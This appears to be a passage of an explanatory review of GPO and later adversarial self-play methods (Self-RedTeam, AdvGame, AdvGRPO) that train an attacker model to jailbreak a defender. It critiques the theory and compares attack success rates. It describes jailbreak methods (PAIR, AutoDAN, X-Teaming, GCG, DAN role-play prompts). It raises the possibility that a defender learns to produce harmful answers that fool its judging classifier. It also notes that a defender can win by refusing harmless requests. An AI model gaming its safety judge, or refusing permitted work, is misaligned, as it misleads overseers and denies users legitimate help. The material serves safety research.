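Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their theory, unlike their experiments, averages the models and uses entropy to analyse diversity. The most important difference is probably that the theory assumes exact optimisation. In every round, the idealised models find the best possible distribution over all texts. In practice, PPO takes a limited number of noisy steps, and a 7-billion-parameter network can't represent every distribution.

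The idealised models also start from uniform distributions, so the defender at first gives every string of tokens the same probability, and nearly all its answers are gibberish. The real defender starts as a fluent assistant, which should make learning much easier.

Using the averaged defender would mean storing the model from every round and picking one at random for each answer. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the storage and computation this requires as prohibitive for language models. The paper studies a different game, in which two models compete to write the answer people prefer, but the same problem would arise here.

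In many games, keeping only the final pair would be risky. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) describes multiplicative weights as converging only on average. Orabona gives a simple example with a related method. One player chooses $x$ to lower $(x-5)(y-5)$, and the other chooses $y$ to raise it. Their average choices approach the equilibrium, $x = y = 5$, but the choices themselves never settle.

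In the idealised version of GPO, the defender moves steadily towards the best answers whatever the adversary does, and the adversary then settles on the prompts where those answers score worst, so the two don't go in circles. After ten rounds of the two-prompt example, the final pair is better than the averaged pair, with a Nash gap of 0.004 compared with 0.058, because the average still includes the poor early rounds. The theorem doesn't rule out real networks going in circles, which could happen, for instance, if learning to handle new attacks made the defender forget old ones.

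The proof also assumes a fixed payoff, but GPO's diversity reward for a prompt falls as the adversary repeats that prompt. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that averaged strategies can fail to reach equilibrium when payoffs change in a repeating cycle, even if the equilibrium doesn't change. GPO's payoffs don't follow such a cycle, so this isn't a direct counterexample, but Zheng and colleagues would still need a new argument for the adversary. The idealised defender would be unaffected because it doesn't depend on the diversity reward.

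### How many rounds the bound requires

Even if we accept all the assumptions, the bound is far too loose to say anything about a realistic run. The defender's share of it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln|\mathcal{Y}|}{T}}$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers. Zheng and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $32{,}000^{512}$ possible answers of that length, and $\ln|\mathcal{Y}|$ is about 5,311.

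Safety scores run from 0 to 1, so a bound above 1 carries no information. This bound falls below 1 only after about 10,600 rounds, and below 0.1 only after about 1.06 million. The actual run probably lasted about one and a half rounds. The adversary's share of the bound has the same form, with the number of possible prompts in place of $|\mathcal{Y}|$.

These figures are upper limits, so they don't show that GPO converges slowly. Much of their size comes from the uniform start. If the starting model gave the best answer to a prompt with probability 1 in 1,000, $\ln 1{,}000$, or about 6.9, would replace 5,311 for that prompt, and the bound would fall below 0.1 after about 1,400 rounds.

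The rest comes from taking small steps. In general, a player needs small steps in case its opponent changes, but the scores of the defender's answers to a given prompt never change. With exact optimisation and a $\beta$ close to zero, the idealised defender could find the best answer to every prompt in a single round. Real training is hard because a neural network has to find those answers, and the theorem assumes this difficulty doesn't exist.

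### Errors in the proof

The proof contains several slips. For example, in the theorem $\beta$ and $\eta$ are the inverses of the step sizes, and they must grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, which makes the steps small. The appendix uses the same letters for the step sizes themselves, so it sets them in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

Some signs are also wrong. As printed, the adversary's solved update favours prompts that the defender answers well, and the entropy variant favours prompts that were already common in the previous round. The EMNLP version weights the entropy bonus by $\eta$, where the preprint uses a separate weight $\gamma$. Since $\eta$ has to grow with $T$, the bonus would be larger in longer runs and eventually outweigh the safety score.

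A more serious slip is that Zheng and colleagues measure the adversary's regret against the averaged defender, although the adversary's updates respond to each round's defender. The bound they cite therefore doesn't apply to the regret they define. The standard argument in Orabona compares each player with the opponents it actually faced, so the adversary's bound holds. A fixed $\beta$ is enough for the defender, because its shortfall on any prompt in round $t$ is at most $\beta\ln|\mathcal{Y}|/t$, and the average of these shortfalls also goes to zero. With this correction, the idealised conclusion still holds.

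### A theorem about safety itself

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* proves that the defender answers every prompt safely at any Nash equilibrium. GPO's theorem does not show this, and in the two-prompt game an equilibrium can include unsafe answers.

The proof assumes that an unsafe answer scores −1 and that a refusal scores zero because it counts as a safe but low-quality answer. The argument would still work if refusals scored higher, but not if they could score below zero, because refusing would then no longer guarantee the defender a payoff of at least zero.

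The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but language models usually sample their answers. For a defender that samples, the theorem guarantees only an average score of at least zero on every prompt, which still allows some unsafe answers. Suppose the best answer scores 0 on one prompt and 1 on another. A defender that gave the second prompt its best answer half the time and an unsafe answer scoring −1 the other half would average 0 on it, so the attacker would gain nothing by choosing that prompt over the first.

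Unlike GPO's theorem, this one doesn't cover whether training reaches an equilibrium, and the paper's appendix acknowledges this. Self-RedTeam's training also includes rewards for correct formatting and faithful rewriting, which aren't part of the zero-sum game. The appendix treats these as soft limits on which strategies the players may use. If the penalties for breaking the limits are strong enough, the solution should be close to an equilibrium of the game with the limits strictly enforced, but the researchers only infer from the defender's good test results that their penalties were strong enough.

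## What the experiments found

In experiments that Zheng and colleagues published in June 2024, GPO's defender gave far fewer unsafe answers than a model trained with ordinary RLHF. They used only one base model, Llama 2, which newer models have long since replaced, so the comparison between methods is more useful today than the rates of unsafe answers.

### How safe the defender became

Zheng and colleagues tested the defender on three sets of harmful prompts. They took 2,000 from the part of Anthropic's red-teaming data not used in training, and 700 from BeaverTails, a dataset covering many sensitive topics. The other 360 came from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to an online chatbot, and had all drawn harmful replies there. The separate jailbreak experiment used attack types from Salad-Bench that the adversary hadn't seen in training.

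Llama Guard classified the answers. It labels an answer by writing "safe" or "unsafe", so its probabilities for those two words can be used as a score. An answer counted as unsafe if the probability of "unsafe" was above 50%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts that led to an unsafe answer.

| Defender | Anthropic | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | Salad-Bench jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
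| SFT only | 30.18% | 34.22% | 37.50% | 23.44% |
| RLHF | 10.89% | 8.28% | 24.06% | 16.67% |
| GPO without diversity reward | 9.27% | 7.81% | 21.88% | 15.36% |
| GPO with diversity reward | 4.54% | 3.44% | 14.37% | 10.42% |

Between three quarters and nine tenths of GPO's improvement over RLHF appeared only when the diversity reward was added. Without that reward, GPO may be no better than RLHF. The published percentages fit 640 BeaverTails prompts and 320 ToxicChat prompts rather than 700 and 360, perhaps because the test code dropped incomplete batches of 64. If the smaller counts are right, GPO without the diversity reward beat RLHF by only 3 prompts on BeaverTails and 7 on ToxicChat. The ToxicChat gap is 2.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3 points if we treat the two results as independent samples. With the diversity reward, the gap grows to 9.7 points, about three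 times its standard error.

These standard errors account only for the choice of test prompts. Results can also vary between training runs, and the tables have no error bars. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a later attacker-defender system, AdvGRPO, with three random seeds. Its ASR averaged 21.8% on WildJailbreak, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, and 4.9% on HarmBench, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Variation of that size could explain some of GPO's smaller gains. But GPO with the diversity reward also came out ahead in the jailbreak experiment, which used separately trained models, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

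### How good the adversary became

Zheng and colleagues also tested the adversary as an attack tool. They had it rewrite the test prompts and sent the results to Llama-2-7b-chat, Vicuna-7B and their own RLHF-trained model. On the Anthropic prompts, the originals succeeded 15.88% of the time, averaged over the three targets. An attacker trained in a single round against the unchanging SFT model reached 37.72%, and GPO's adversary with the diversity reward reached 48.57%. Its prompts were more varied, with a diversity score of 0.70 versus 0.52.

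Adding the diversity reward to the single-round attacker raised its diversity to 0.88 but lowered its success rate to 33.60%. In GPO, the same reward improved both diversity and success rate. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the SFT model was too easy an opponent for an attacker to learn to be both varied and effective. The ToxicChat results support this explanation. With the reward, both attackers had a diversity score of 0.86, but GPO's succeeded 40.73% of the time and the single-round one 32.14%. These rates count any unsafe answer, even if the attacker's rewriting changed the original request.

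Later attackers are much stronger. AdvGRPO's best attacker, which has 14 billion parameters and uses up to five turns of conversation, succeeded on 91% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1, the model it had trained against. It also succeeded on 82% to 88.5% against three small models it had not trained against. A Llama model with its refusals removed succeeded on at most 14% against GPT-4.1, so removing refusals isn't enough to make a model a strong attacker.

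### Helpfulness and other defences

The EMNLP version tested general answer quality with MT-Bench, which GPT-4 graded out of 10. The SFT model scored 5.82, RLHF 6.11, plain GPO 6.02 and GPO with the diversity reward 6.22. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPO with the diversity reward and the SFT model directly, it preferred GPO 35% of the time and the SFT model 16% of the time, with ties in the rest. GPO therefore doesn't seem to have damaged ordinary conversation, though the diversity version's lead of 0.11 over RLHF is too small to mean much.

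MT-Bench doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a Linux computer. This is a serious gap, because GPO's defender can win its game by refusing everything. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* shows that a general test can largely miss this problem. After training with a different defence, LLM-LAT, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 55.2% of such harmless requests in the XSTest benchmark, down from 94.8%. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a general test of following instructions, fell only from 35.0% to 32.2%.

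Zheng and colleagues also compared GPO with SafeDecoding, which makes a model more likely to choose words that lead to a refusal.

| Defence | Anthropic | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | 7.76% | 6.92% | 18.06% |
| GPO with diversity reward | 4.54% | 3.44% | 14.37% |

GPO won on all three sets, but it would have lost on each without the diversity reward. The conditions may also have differed, since 6.92% doesn't correspond to a whole number of prompts out of 640 or 700.

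### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

The RLHF model trained on a fixed set of prompts, while GPO's defender trained on prompts that were more varied and aimed at its weaknesses. To separate the effects of variety and targeting, Zheng and colleagues would have needed another defender trained on equally varied but fixed prompts. They report a "Paraphrase" baseline, but its attack success rate is always within three points of the SFT model's, so it probably involved no reinforcement learning. Since the diversity reward brought most of the gain, a varied fixed set might have done nearly as well.

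The Self-RedTeam experiments come closer to this test. They compared two Qwen2.5-14B defenders, one trained on fixed prompts and one whose training included prompts rewritten by an attacker that learned alongside it. Both defenders also received supervised fine-tuning to preserve their conversational ability.

| Measure | Original model | Fixed prompts | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak ASR | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
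| HarmBench ASR | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN ASR | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

The learning attacker helped on WildJailbreak in all five trained models. On DAN, a set of prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules, the attacker helped in only one, a Llama model that started with its refusals removed. WildJailbreak also supplied the training seeds, so the benefit was most consistent on attacks that resembled the training data.

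Even the WildJailbreak result doesn't show that the attacker has to keep learning, because the fixed prompts were all undisguised requests, and a fixed set of disguised ones might have worked too. The defender trained against the learning attacker also had 50% more training examples, which explains its longer training time. When both defenders also received supervised fine-tuning, the extra time shrank to about 15% on Qwen2.5-7B and disappeared on Llama 3.1 8B.

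The best evidence on the value of a learning attacker is an ablation in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, in which AdvGame's attacker learned only to format its prompts correctly. On Qwen2.5-7B, training with this attacker achieved about 87% of the full method's reduction in attack success rate on WildJailbreak. On DAN, it cut the rate from 36.3% to 15.0%, compared with 10.3% for the full method. Training the attacker to attack seems to help, but most of the improvement came without it. The format-only attacker's prompts may also have been less varied, which could explain some of the remaining difference.

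### Attacks aimed at the finished defender

The GPO tests used prompts written without reference to the finished defender, but a real attacker can read a refusal and try again. PAIR automates this by having a second language model revise the prompt after each answer. AutoDAN repeatedly mutates and recombines prompts, keeping the ones that work best. X-Teaming spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation.

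Self-RedTeam made Qwen2.5-14B more resistant to all three attacks. PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, AutoDAN's from 17.0% to 10.5%, and X-Teaming's from 76% to 66% on a sample of 50 requests. But the researchers compared the result only with the original model, not with the defender trained on fixed prompts, so the improvement may not be due to the attacker's learning.

AdvGame's Qwen2.5-7B defender did better, with PAIR's success rate falling from 45.0% to 7.2%. It was weaker against GCG, which uses the model's weights to find unreadable strings of text that break its defences. GCG's success rate fell from 61.6% to 25.3%, whereas HarmBench's ready-made attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time. GPO's low attack success rates would probably rise too if someone attacked its defender directly.

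### Could the defender have fooled the judge?

Zheng and colleagues don't make clear whether Llama Guard supplied the training scores as well as the final judgements. If it did, the defender could have learned to produce harmful answers that Llama Guard misclassifies as safe, and these would have counted as successes in the test.

Self-RedTeam used the WildGuard classifier in training but other judges for the three adaptive attacks: HarmBench's classifier for PAIR and AutoDAN, and GPT-4o for X-Teaming. A version trained with another classifier, Qwen3Guard, did better than the WildGuard-trained version on 8 of 11 safety measures. The results from the other judges and from the Qwen3Guard version both suggest that most of the improvement was real.

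In the original tests, Self-RedTeam lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ASR on DAN from 39.0% to 22.2%. But when AdvGame tested the same trained model with GPT-4o as the judge, ASR was 36.3% both before and after training. The improvement on WildJailbreak remained. The model may have learned to fool the original classifier, but the two teams' judges also had different instructions, which could explain the discrepancy. Still, a GPO result that rests on Llama Guard alone needs checking with another judge.

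### Three later methods on the same model

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO have all been used to train Qwen2.5-7B as a defender. Like GPO, AdvGRPO uses separate models and updates them in turns, but it also rewards the defender for helpful answers to harmless requests. It trains the attacker alone before the game begins. Bullwinkel and colleagues took their figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from the AdvGame paper, so the table includes the original model's scores from both sets of tests. The first four columns of figures show ASR, and the last two show the share of harmless prompts answered.

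| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless WildJailbreak | Harmless XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, AdvGame's tests | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% | 100.0% | 82.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Original, AdvGRPO's tests | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
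| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

The two original rows describe the same model, so the differences between them come from the tests. These differences account for AdvGRPO's apparent advantage on XSTest, where neither AdvGRPO nor AdvGame changed the score much from its own starting point. AdvGame looks strongest against attacks, with the largest relative reductions on WildJailbreak and DAN. The WildJailbreak result overstates its advantage, though, because AdvGame took its harmful training requests from that dataset and AdvGRPO didn't.

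The results also depend on the base model. On Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame lowered the attack success rate on DAN only from 49.3% to 42.0%, and the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Zheng and colleagues couldn't have noticed a difference like this with results from only one base model.

In AdvGRPO, training against a stronger attacker made the defender safer but also more likely to refuse harmless prompts. Replacing the 7B attacker with the 14B one lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak by 10.5 points, about twice the standard deviation between seeds. The share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the defender answered also fell by 6.8 points. The change on DAN was small enough to be noise.

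Bullwinkel and colleagues found that removing the attacker's head start raised the average WildJailbreak ASR from 21.8% to 32.1%, though results varied widely between seeds. They explain that a weak attacker rarely succeeds, so the defender has little to learn from. This could be a problem for GPO, whose adversary could do no more than paraphrase when the defender took its first turn. Turn length seems to matter less. Switching after every step instead of every ten gave a WildJailbreak ASR of 22.9%, and the difference from 21.8% is well within the variation between seeds.

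### Keeping the attacks varied

Self-RedTeam's attacker repeated both topics and tactics when it trained against a frozen defender, and 86.3% of its attacks embedded the request in a detailed scenario. When the attacker and defender trained together, no tactic accounted for more than 29.8% of attacks.

AdvGRPO's attacker became repetitive even though its defender was learning. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two techniques that encourage more varied word choices, but neither solved the problem. They think this narrow range of attacks may explain their defender's weak results on DAN, and they propose rewarding the attacker for new strategies.

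GPO's results support the general idea of rewarding variety. But GPO's reward compares the wording and meaning of prompts, so an adversary could still score well by applying one tactic to many different topics. Zheng and colleagues measured diversity the same way, so their scores can't rule this out.

### Beyond safety

For tasks such as reasoning, the adversary's reward would probably have to change. An adversary rewarded for low scores could write impossible or meaningless requests. No answer can satisfy such requests, and the defender would learn nothing from them.

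Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* with a method called eva. A "creator" looks for prompts on which the model's sampled answers get very different scores, since the model can evidently do well on them but doesn't do so reliably. The creator then writes variations of those prompts, and a "solver" trains on them. With direct preference optimization, a common training method, eva raised Gemma 2 9B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 51.6% to 60.1% without new human-written prompts.

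Choosing prompts to suit the model can therefore help with tasks other than safety too. But the prompt creator in eva follows a fixed procedure for selecting and rewriting prompts, rather than learning from the solver's failures through reinforcement learning. So this result doesn't show that GPO's trained adversary would work as well.
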